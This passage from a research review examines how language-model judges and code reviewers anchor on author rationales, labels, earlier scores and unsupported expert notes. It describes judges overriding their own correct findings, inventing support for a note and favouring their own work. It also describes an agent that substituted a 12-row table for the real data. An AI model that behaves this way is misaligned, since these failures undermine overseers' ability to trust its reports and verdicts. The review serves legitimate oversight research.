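The researchers then tried the rewording on 192 pairs they had not used to choose it. Detection rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, a net gain of 5 functions out of 66 (p = 0.30). They concluded that the original result was too optimistic because they had selected the best of four changes on the same functions they used to measure it. The best-scoring option is usually both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise argues that prompts in general need separate test data even if the model learns nothing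 from the examples, because the researcher has learned which prompt scores well on them.

Such overestimates can be large. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a small set of items. The final scores on those items exceeded accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

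Selection may not fully explain Liu and Gao's failed replication. The new functions were up to 300 lines long and could contain any type of fault, and the model found far fewer of the faults under every presentation. The test was also small, and a rough 95% interval for the gain on the 66 functions runs from −4 to +19 points, which just includes the original gain of 18. The replication gives good reason to doubt that the effect is as large as first reported, but it doesn't show that the rewording is useless.

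The lesson applies to rationales as well as remedies, since an experimenter can keep rewriting a misleading rationale until it misleads reviewers. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment that differed in model, prompt, question and other details. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher who reported only one version could have claimed almost any result. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their exact prompts in advance and disclose how many others they tried.

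Fixing a prompt in advance is difficult if the researcher still has to develop it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests that researchers first register how they will develop and validate the prompt, then register the final version before the main experiment. Liu and Gao similarly separated development from testing after the failure, though without a formal registration. They developed new strategies on 237 fresh pairs, chose one by a rule they had fixed beforehand, and tested it once on another 300.

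### Checking each claim separately

The strategy they chose separates checking the notes from the audit. The first request asks the model to compare each claim with the code. The second asks for the audit and includes the notes, with the refuted claims listed separately as contradicted by the code. The next table shows detection under false assurances for this strategy and for the rewording. "Gained" counts vulnerable functions that the model found only with the changed presentation, and "lost" counts those it found only with the original.

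| Strategy, model and set | Original → changed | Gained / lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, deepseek-chat, first set | 0.64 → 0.82 | 16 / 1 | 0.001 (corrected) |
| Rewording, deepseek-chat, held-out set | 0.38 → 0.45 | 10 / 5 | 0.30 |
| Separate check, deepseek-chat, development set | 0.59 → 0.72 | 18 / 5 | 0.032 (corrected) |
| Separate check, deepseek-chat, test set | 0.54 → 0.66 | 23 / 6 | 0.002 |
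| Separate check, qwen-plus, test set | 0.78 → 0.84 | 15 / 7 | 0.13 |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat (95% interval +5 to +19) is the study's most reliable evidence for any remedy, because the researchers fixed the hypothesis and the strategy before running the test. Its accuracy with true notes did not change. The 6-point gain for qwen-plus was not significant, and its 5-point drop in detection with true notes could also be chance. The separate check doubles the number of requests, but the extra ones have short answers.

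Part of the gain may come from how the researchers placed the falsehoods. Each false assurance concerned an operation near the repaired lines and often claimed the very check that was missing. An auditor told that the code contradicts the claim "pps_id >= 0 is checked" therefore learns that the check is missing. The results fit this explanation. On the test set, deepseek-chat found about 60% of the vulnerable functions with the original presentation of true notes, but 66% with false assurances and the separate check. On the development set, showing the refuted claims gained 13 points, while withholding them gained 6.

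This isn't a flaw in the remedy, because an author's false claim about a missing check would help a reviewer in the same way once someone refuted it. Refuting a false claim about something else would give no such hint, and the gain would probably be smaller. The test didn't measure how much smaller, because it included no false assurances about unrelated operations.

Liu and Gao also tested a natural remedy for anchoring, in which the model reaches a verdict before it sees the notes and then reconsiders. On the development set, this raised accuracy by 5 points when all the notes were true (p = 0.023), and no other strategy made true notes measurably more useful. The 5-point gain against false assurances was not significant. If the model misses a defect before it sees the notes, it has no correct verdict to keep when it reconsiders.

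Reviewing without the conversation that produced the work may not be enough either. In data that Song reanalysed, a reviewer without that conversation scored only 1.5 points higher on a combined measure of detection and precision than one that kept it, and the difference was not significant. The two reviewers also differed in whether they saw the original request. Neither had to check the author's claims one by one, the step that helped deepseek-chat.

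### Short functions and easily refuted falsehoods

The false assurances in this study were unusually easy to disprove, because reading the cited line was enough. Liu and Gao suggest that real errors would be harder to refute, so their results may understate the effect. That is plausible for subtle mistakes, such as a check that exists but covers the wrong variable. But the prompt also described the analysis as exact, which no author can count on, and this could have made the models more trusting than they would be with a pull request description. The first feature could make the measured effect too small and the second too large, and the study can't show which matters more.

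The models also saw each function in isolation, as in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, so they could not read the calling code. A reviewer with the whole repository could settle more claims, but an author could also make claims that take much longer to check. For example, the reviewer would have to read other files to check a claim that the calling code has already validated the input, while the false notes on the main set never required reading more than 150 lines.

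Liu and Gao used one wording for each kind of note. Nine of the eleven models ran without a separate reasoning stage, and the other two were set to low reasoning effort because at the normal level they often used up their allowance before giving a verdict. Both of these showed the asymmetry, but only deepseek-v4-pro found fewer vulnerable functions after a false assurance, and its result is based on 29 functions. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that reason at length before judging the code.

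## Judges shown true, flipped and placebo labels

Liu and Gao kept the format of their notes fixed and changed only whether the notes were true. A larger group of experiments applies the same idea to a simpler task, in which a language model acts as a judge and grades an answer or picks the better of two. The researchers attach a label or an earlier score without changing the answer. Because this cue is only a few words long, they can state it truthfully, reverse it, or replace it with an uninformative one.

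Comparing these versions separates two ways a rationale could influence a reviewer. The reviewer may respond to what the rationale claims, or to its mere presence, whatever it claims. Checking the claims would help only with the first.

### Labels on two equal summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open models two summaries of the same document and asked which was better, with ties allowed. In most of the experiment, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases, so neither should have won. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties.

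The labels named each summary's supposed source, either a language model or a traditional program that copies sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | The first summary labelled as the language model's, the second as the traditional program's |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carries no information |
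| Reveal-after | Flipped labels, then the true ones after the judge has given a verdict |

"True" is used loosely here, since a language model wrote both summaries. Tapwal and colleagues tested each condition with three protocols. In the direct protocol, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. In the criteria protocol, it considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the evidence-first protocol, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes that quote the texts. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can't edit, and the scores determine the verdict.

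The next table gives the range across the five judges, calculated from the published counts. The last three columns show the percentage-point change in the share of verdicts that the paper records as favouring the first summary.

| Protocol | Ties when blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | +29 to +49 | +26 to +49 | −23 to +45 |
| Criteria | 71% to 84% | +55 to +71 | +54 to +69 | −4 to +67 |
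| Evidence-first | 82% to 94% | 0 to +1 | 0 to +1 | 0 to +1 |

The judges were more susceptible to the labels when asked to consider criteria than when asked directly for a verdict. With the evidence-first protocol, the labels hardly changed their verdicts, mostly because the judges kept calling the pairs ties. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would be just as unaffected by the labels. Tapwal and colleagues don't report whether evidence-first judges still pick the better summary when one is better.

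### Measuring movement towards the label

Tapwal and colleagues summarise these shifts with a metric called Label-Anchoring in Outcomes (LAO). It compares the verdicts in a labelled condition with the blind verdicts and asks what share of the movement went in the label's direction:

LAO = L / (L + O + T + ε)

L is the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O is the rise for the other summary, and T is the rise in ties. A fall in any of these counts as zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means that all the movement followed the label, and 0 means that none did.

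LAO is a ratio, so it can be high even when few verdicts move. With true labels, Qwen2.5-7B under the evidence-first protocol went from 58 to 68 verdicts per thousand for the favoured summary and from 57 to 60 for the other, which gives 0.010 / 0.013, or 0.77. That score looks like strong anchoring even though only about one verdict in a hundred moved. Llama-3.1-8B under the direct protocol scored 1.00 after a shift of 39 points. Direct judges never declared a tie, so their LAO could only be about 1 or about 0, and a single changed verdict could decide which. Tapwal and colleagues also define an absolute measure, L, which is more useful than LAO.

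If judges follow the content of the labels, they should switch to the other summary when the labels are flipped. The direct judges appear not to have done so, because the counts show them moving towards the first summary under both true and flipped labels. In the main text, Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the direct judges ignored the misleading labels, with an LAO of about 0. In the appendix, they describe the same counts as strong anchoring on those labels, which makes sense only if "first" in the appendix means whichever summary carried the language-model label.

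The 80% figure for flipped labels can be read in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions. Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary 54% of the time when blind and 100% of the time with true labels. If it still chose that summary 80% of the time with flipped labels, the two labelled conditions average 90%. That average is 36 points above the blind rate and only 10 points from each condition, so most of the effect would come from the presence of labels. If the 80% refers to the summary that the flipped labels favoured, the model chose the first summary only 20% of the time. The labelled conditions then average 60%, so the presence of labels accounts for 6 points and their content for 40.

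The reveal-after condition fits the second reading better. After learning the true labels, the direct judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Judges that had already chosen the first summary despite its wrong label would have had little reason to switch after learning that it deserved the better label. Even so, the study can't be used to estimate the effect of content without knowing what the counts mean, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

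The judges also saw two copies of the same text with different labels. They called 976 to 987 of every 1,000 pairs ties, so the labels had almost no influence when there was no difference in wording to justify a preference. The paper gives only one set of counts for this test. These counts probably don't come from the direct protocol, because the judges never declared a tie in the other tests that used it.

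### When the label is right

A judge that agrees with a true label may have followed the label or reached the same verdict independently. When Tapwal and colleagues paired a language model's summary with one from a traditional program, the judges chose the language model's in 97% to 100% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the language model's summaries being better. If so, a judge that read both texts carefully would give nearly the same verdicts as one that only copied the true label.

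When a reviewer approves a correct change whose description says it is correct, the approval could come from the description or from the change itself. To separate the two, the researcher needs cases in which the description and the truth disagree. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by crossing the real source of a piece of work with the source on its label. Ten models graded sets of 20 story elements that models had picked from a fixed list, which removed differences in writing style. Each judge saw its own selections and other models' selections, matched so that it had graded them about equally without labels. Each selection carried a label describing it as either the judge's "own selection" or another model's.

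On a 7-point scale, selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on their real source, while those labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. The label shifted the grade by about 0.4 points, and the real source barely changed it. Chae and colleagues also compared these scores with blind grades and found that "own" labels raised scores and "other" labels lowered them, which they couldn't have learned by comparing the two labels alone.

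Their labels did not name any model because a model's name brings its reputation to mind. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text.

True labels can also change people's choices. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), human participants picked AI-written passages as the better match to a literary style 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time with correct authorship labels. This shift can't be counted as an error, because a style preference has no correct answer.

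### What counts as a placebo

A placebo shows how much of an effect comes from adding text of any kind, so it should resemble the real cue but give no reason to prefer either verdict. The badge in Tapwal and colleagues' experiment carried no information, but it was designed to look credible, and a credible badge suggests a verdict. The badge shifted most direct judges by 21 to 45 points, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline for the other labels.

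Cai and colleagues used a second placebo besides the generic text that barely affected their judges. It was a real chain of reasoning from a different question in the same field. It made all 14 judges more likely to reject, and raised the rejection of correct answers by 30.7 points. A mismatched explanation therefore isn't neutral, because the judge can notice that it doesn't fit.

When judges saw a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With the generic text, they accepted 10%, which is a rough estimate of how many verdicts reverse when nothing relevant has changed.

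A placebo can also show that an explanation isn't helping. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two model judges were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. The differences were not significant, but with 240 judgements in each of the two explanation arms, the test could easily miss a gain of a few points.

### An earlier score and the details around it

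In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, where a random low score pulled down most judges' grades, the judges saw one of three versions of each prompt:

- The task, the answer and the grading rubric, with no history.
- The same, plus a statement that the answer was a revision.
- The same, plus an attempt number from 1 to 4 and the random earlier score, between 0 and just under 4.

The earlier score was always below 4 because the researchers were imitating a system that accepts answers scoring 4 or more and sends the rest back for revision. Comparing the second version with the first measures the effect of calling the work a revision, and comparing the third with the first measures the effect of the full history. The difference between the second and third versions doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the third also adds the attempt number and changes the layout. Kapetanovic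 and colleagues say separating these effects would require a matched prompt containing an irrelevant number.

When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full history. Calling it a revision therefore accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64-point drop, and the other additions together account for the rest. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 barely changed the probabilities GPT-4.1 assigned to each grade, which suggests that for this text the presence of a low score mattered more than its value.

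The full history had very different effects on the eight models:

| Model | Change in average score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
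| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | +4.2 |

Average scores fell by 0.34 for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. Each figure comes from five tasks with one answer each, so the 185,271 valid grades give precise results for these 20 texts but much weaker evidence about other texts.

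### Two simple remedies

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt, first with GPT-4.1 grading a single summary. Showing GPT-4.1 the full history lowered the grade it gave by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt. The drop was 0.63 when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis of each criterion, and 0.46 when it warned the judge to disregard earlier scores and revision details.

With the ordinary prompt, the grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. With the warning, the grade no longer depended on the value of that score, but showing a score still affected the grade.

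The warning worked better in a second test, which used messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. For 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong category as the earlier verdict:

| Prompt | Accuracy without history | Accuracy with wrong label | Correct verdicts that became the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
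| Step-by-step analysis | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

The warning's advantage over the ordinary prompt was statistically significant, while the step-by-step result was too uncertain to distinguish from it. On 222 other messages that an earlier classifier had sorted wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without any history and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. The warning raised these rates to 29.7% and 22.5%, so seeing the wrong label still reduced corrections. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out the earlier label wherever the system allows it, which avoids the problem altogether.

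### Justifications that leave out the cue

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used cue swapping to measure how labels influence a judge's choice. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two answers and gave a brief reason. In one run, the first answer was labeled as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950. In another run, the labels were swapped. The answers and their order stayed the same, so neither answer quality nor a preference for the first position could explain a difference between runs.

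On 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950. This 30-point gap is a net change, so more than 30 verdicts may have changed if some moved the other way. It also doesn't show whether the new date helped or the old one hurt. Gemini's gap was 16 points. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its justifications, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

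The prompt contributed to the labels' absence from the justifications, since it asked why the chosen answer was better and the model wrote its reason after choosing. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models and more kinds of label, found that some justifications did mention the labels. On the factual questions, a large Qwen model mentioned the dates in 57% of its justifications, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. It mentioned labels giving the author's ethnicity in 46%, while its choices shifted by only 3 points.

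A model's own account of its review, like the developers' accounts in Spadini and colleagues' experiment, therefore can't show whether the author's description anchored it. A reviewer may rely on the description without mentioning it, or discuss it at length and reach the same verdict they would have reached without it. Even a reviewer who sincerely reports checking the code independently may have been influenced by the description.

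### Preferences and planted defects

Most of these experiments measure ratings or preferences, not whether judges detect planted defects. A grade of 3.8 instead of 4.2 may be a mistake, but the text contains no known fault that would prove it. A judge comparing two equal summaries has little reason to resist a label, whereas a reviewer reading code with a missing bounds check has something definite to find. The small effect on code reviews is consistent with labels having less influence when there is a definite fault to find. However, Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same rubric for code reviews and summaries, and the grades may not have depended much on whether the judge could find bugs.

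The compliance test is the closest to defect detection because people had established the right category for each message. GPT-4.1's accuracy on that test fell by 7.8 points when it was shown a wrong category with no argument for it. An author's explanation usually includes an argument, which might make it more persuasive or give the reviewer something specific to refute.

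## Reviewers that can run code and check for themselves

The judges in the label experiments could only read. A reviewer of code can also run it, open the files it produced or query the database it changed, which should make a false claim easier to catch. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tools help judges on 516 records of work by AI agents. The tools raised the F1 score, which combines precision and detection, by about 13 points for both models they tested as judges.

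*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges with tools still anchor on what someone tells them. Four models judged whether an agent had completed its task. Each judge saw the agent's full record and could inspect the finished files, database or web pages. In one arm, a sentence in the judge's standing instructions also said, without giving evidence, that an expert had pre-screened the run and reached a verdict.

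### Two hundred migrated customers

In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database table. A judge without the note counted the new rows, checked the range of ID numbers and the fields that had to stay empty, and compared some records with the task data. It passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.99.

When given the note that the agent had definitely not succeeded, the judge ran much the same checks and found the same 200 rows. It then went back to the database and counted again to reconcile its finding with the expert's claim, and still found no fault. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but judged that the agent had failed, with a confidence of 0.7, because "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence". It also listed the expert's opinion among its evidence. The text-only judges that Marioriyad and colleagues studied rarely acknowledged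 their cues so openly.

### Four judges and five datasets

The judges were Claude Opus 4.7 (some passages of the paper give the version as 4.6), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each reviewed about 980 records. Three of the five datasets came from Shi and colleagues and cover databases (Postgres), file handling (Filesystem) and web research (Deep Search). The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. Brown and colleagues say automatic checkers produced the correct verdicts, but human annotators produced Shi and colleagues' labels for Deep Search.

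Each judge reviewed each record three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then reviewed the record three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. If the judge had passed the run, the note said that an expert had "determined with confidence that the agent left some of the task's requirements UNMET". If the judge had failed it, the note said that the agent had met all of them. The note was therefore true only where the judge's majority verdict had been wrong.

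The arm without a note still contained the agent's account of its own work, so every arm included some rationale. The experiment therefore measures what an outside verdict adds to the author's account. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives the agent's part in writing such records as a reason to distrust them.

### How many correct verdicts flipped

Brown and colleagues report the harmful flip rate:

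harmful flip rate = items right without the note and wrong with it / items right without the note

| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Filesystem | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Deep Search | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| Average of the five | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |
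| All items pooled | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches Opus's average. The 77% for Qwen is a very rough estimate because it represents 36 of 47 verdicts, which come from at most 18 different tasks. The last two rows differ because SWE-bench Verified supplies more than half of the items.

The researchers suggest that judges flip less when they can settle the question by running something, such as the software tests in SWE-bench Verified. The counts don't support this well. Pooled over the four judges, the flip rate is 22% on SWE-bench Verified and 21% on Deep Search, where the judges could consult only web pages. Sonnet's 3% on SWE-bench Verified may instead be low because Sonnet also wrote the repairs in that dataset and may favour its own work.

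Without a note, the judges were about equally accurate, at 71% to 76%. Opus was the most accurate, but if a note opposed it only where it was right, its accuracy would fall from 76% to 47%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet's would fall from 75% to 67%. If we also count the wrong verdicts that the note corrected, Opus would fall only to 62% and Sonnet would stay at 75%. Brown and colleagues treat these figures as the effect of a stale note that could point either way. But a note that pointed either way at random would agree with the judge half the time and probably change little in those cases, so Opus would lose about 7 points instead of 14.

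On four datasets, notes asserting failure overturned correct verdicts more often than notes asserting success. On Deep Search, notes asserting failure overturned 53% of correct passes, while notes asserting success overturned 14% of correct fails. The order reversed on SWE-bench Verified, where the rates were 21% for failure notes and 36% for success notes. Authors usually claim success, so the rates for success notes, which ranged from 5% on Terminal-Bench to 36%, are closer to the risk from an author's rationale.

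Liu and Gao's models were instead more vulnerable to false assurances than to false alarms. The wording may explain the difference, because each of their alarms named one operation to check. A judge told only that "some" requirements are unmet has to confirm every requirement to refute the note.

### The missing comparison with chance

Brown and colleagues argue that taking the majority of three runs lets them attribute any change to the note instead of to random variation, but a majority only reduces this variation. If a judge reaches the right verdict on some item in 80% of single runs, a majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time even without a note. Counting only the items that the judge first got right also inflates the rate, for reasons that belong in the discussion of estimating effect size.

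Neither the main results nor the appendices report how often the majority verdict changes between two sets of runs without a note. The published examples do show that the judge's verdict varied between runs. On a web research task about musical instruments in a museum, one of the three runs without a note failed the agent and the other two passed it.

Other studies give a rough idea of the variation to expect, although their judges mostly compared texts and did not investigate with tools:

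| Study | Repeated, identical judgements |
|---|---|
| *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) | Same verdict on 98.2% of agent records judged twice |
| *Reliability without Validity* (2026) | Single runs of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B matched their majority verdict 96% to 97% of the time |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) | Average flip rate of 6.4% over ten runs |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) | Average flip rate of 13.6% |

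Chance at this level can't explain flip rates of 30% or 40%. It could explain much of the result for a weaker note, whose writer admitted "I only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. That note flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets, or 8% of all items pooled. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that even an offhand remark sways a judge. They may be right, but without the missing comparison nobody can tell how many of those verdicts would have changed anyway.

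### Which properties of the note mattered

Brown and colleagues compared wordings with a finer measure than pass or fail. Sonnet read records of failed runs and marked which of seven or nine listed kinds of error each one contained. The notes claimed that the run contained all of them. The effect of a note is the number of kinds it adds to Sonnet's marks, divided by the number Sonnet leaves unmarked without it. If Sonnet marks two of seven kinds without a note and five with one, the note adds three out of a possible five, so the effect is 60%.

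| Property | Versions and their effects |
|---|---|
| Claim or request to check | States that the run has the errors: 65%. Says that a pre-screen flagged them and they should be verified: 22% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Earlier model judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appearing to": 35%. "Possibly": 22% |
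| Position | Standing instructions: 77%. Last user message: 66%. A turn in the agent's own record: 43% |

The request to verify had a third of the effect of the plain statement, though both mentioned an expert's finding. Like the rewording that Liu and Gao tried, the request may work less well on new records.

Two notes that stated an expert's finding in slightly different words had effects of 65% and 80%, so gaps of a few points between sources mean little. The gap between an expert and an earlier model judge is probably real, though. Repeating the note in 25 turns of the agent's record had no more effect than including it in one turn.

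A note that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect as placebo text of equal length. This suggests that the claim matters more than the presence of a note, but Brown and colleagues give no figure for the placebo, so readers can't subtract it from the other effects. The records have no established list of errors, and some of the extra categories may have been correct. None of the notes was attributed to the author. The version placed in the agent's own record, which comes closest to a rationale, had a little over half the effect of the same note in the instructions.

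### Deferring, inventing and stopping early

Brown and colleagues sort the harmful flips into three types. The migration judge is an example of over-trust, in which the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it to agree with the note.

A judge can also invent support for the note, which the researchers call hallucination. In one task, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. It then failed the run because it speculated that a hidden checker would look in a different folder, although its own commands had shown that the folder was the right one.

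The remaining type, under-investigation, seems the one a reassuring rationale is most likely to cause. In one case, an agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees, but built its own 12-row table and analysed that instead. A judge without a note counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. A judge that had read a note saying the work was complete stopped at the 12-row table, after 11 tool calls instead of 30. It noticed that the data looked like a sample, but called this a minor concern and scored the work 95.

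Three models (Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick) classified each flip by majority vote. They saw the task, the note, the correct outcome, and the judge's runs with and without the note. Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, while those of Qwen and GPT-OSS were spread more evenly across the types. Opus helped classify its own failures. The classifiers also had to choose one of the three types, none of which covers a verdict that changed by chance.

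To check the classification, three people independently labelled 97 harmful flips on the pass-or-fail question. They agreed moderately well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.65). Their majority labels attributed 73% of the flips to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to invention. The models' vote matched the human majority on 74% of the flips. It labelled 26 flips as invention, compared with 9 flips for the humans, so the reported share of invention is probably too high. DeepSeek-R1 matched the humans only 34% of the time, about what guessing would give, and Opus alone matched them slightly more often than the three models' vote did.

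The paper also reports that the vote recovered 53 of 59 over-trust cases. The total should apparently be 71, which is 73% of 97 and the only number consistent with the other counts. In that case, the models found about 75% of the over-trust cases, not 90%. The human labels still support the main finding that over-trust is the most common type. However, they cover only the pass-or-fail question, while the shares for each judge also include scores for qualities such as completeness.

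Some deference to an expert is reasonable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes deference as the ordinary process by which a model revises its answer on new information, which fails when the model gives a claim more weight than it deserves as evidence. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and an expert 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The expert is right and the judge wrong in 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075, so when they disagree the expert is right three times out of four. But a judge that has counted the rows and is 99% sure should stand by its verdict, because the expert is then right in only 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8%, of disagreements. By that calculation, the migration judge's mistake was to discard strong evidence of its own, while some of the other flips would be excusable because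 the evidence was ambiguous.

### Longer investigations and more flips

Among the runs with a note, the two Claude judges flipped more often when they took more turns, with a correlation of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The correlation was negative for Qwen (−0.12) and GPT-OSS (−0.27). Brown and colleagues conclude that prompting the proprietary judges to look harder can't fix the problem.

The correlation doesn't establish this, because the judges decided how long to investigate. A hard or ambiguous record takes longer to check and makes a note more likely to change the verdict, so difficulty could explain the correlation. Disagreeing with the note could also make a judge investigate longer, as when the migration judge counted the rows again. The figures also combine datasets with different flip rates and probably different typical lengths, which can create a correlation by itself.

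An experimenter could settle the question by assigning turn limits at random. Shi and colleagues varied the limit and found that judges with more turns scored higher, but they included no misleading notes. Combining their turn limits with Brown and colleagues' notes would show whether longer investigation protects a judge or gives it more time to persuade itself that the note is right.

Brown and colleagues gave every judge tools, so their results show that tools don't prevent anchoring but can't show whether tools reduce it. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, tested judges without tools, which looked at frames from 109 generated video clips and decided whether a requested event, such as a woman drinking from a mug, had happened. Three open models wrongly accepted 7% to 19% of the failed clips, and 78% to 90% when they also saw an execution log that reported success. GPT-5.4-mini's rate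 rose only from 12% to 14%, and the rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not change on smaller samples. A judge without tools can therefore resist a false record, at least of this kind.

### Remedies and the corrections they removed

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. They added one line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. They made the judge list the task's requirements and cite an observation for each. They gave it a page of advice on judging, distilled from its past runs. They also added a second pass that overturned any fail verdict that cited no specific fault.

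The helpful flip rate in the table is the share of wrong verdicts that became correct when the note was added. The last column is calculated from the two rates, assuming a judge that gets 75 of 100 records right without a note.

| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Net change in correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | −1 |
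| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% | −7 |
| Page of advice | 8% | 13% | −3 |
| Second pass on fail verdicts | 16% | 29% | −5 |

The starting rate of 18% is higher than the 11% from Sonnet's pooled counts, so the table is most useful for comparing its rows. Brown and colleagues stress that the warning removed more helpful flips (18 points) than harmful ones (13 points). But the judge has three times as many right verdicts that could flip as wrong ones, so the warning still gave the best result overall.

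The lost corrections would matter more with a real expert, who would usually be right. The note in this experiment was right only where the judge had been wrong, about a quarter of the time. Some corrections came from better investigation. In one case, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the web page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was true. After a note saying that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page, which did not list the film. The classifying models attributed 33% of helpful flips to better investigation, 38% to a new reading of the same evidence, and 29% to deference that happened to be right.

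The results for the warning and the page of advice probably overstate how well they work. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what the note would be, and the page of advice tells the judge that a remark such as "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence. Xu's judges got a similar instruction, to use only the frames, but the open models still accepted 41% to 63% of the failed clips when the log recorded success.

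Other designs restrict what can count as evidence. Xu gives the judge only the material that can settle each requirement, so a judge checking what a video shows never sees the log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lets the judge read everything but accepts a verdict only if a separate model call has checked its evidence against the source. This check might not have stopped the migration judge, because the judge cited the note accurately. The rule would also have to exclude other people's verdicts as evidence.

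## How the designs compare and which confounds remain

The full experiment has four arms (no rationale, accurate, overclaiming and misleading). None of the experiments described so far includes all four while using both an author's rationales and seeded defects. The table shows how much of this design the main experiments cover.

| Experiment | What varied | No rationale | Accurate | Overclaiming | Misleading |
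|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spadini and colleagues | An earlier reviewer's comment | Yes | As a true hint | No | No |
| ribrewguy | The author's self-assessment | Yes, plus an adversarial request | No | Yes | In one package |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Author, task wording, earlier verdict | Yes | Label only | Label only | Label only |
| Liu and Gao | A tool's notes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
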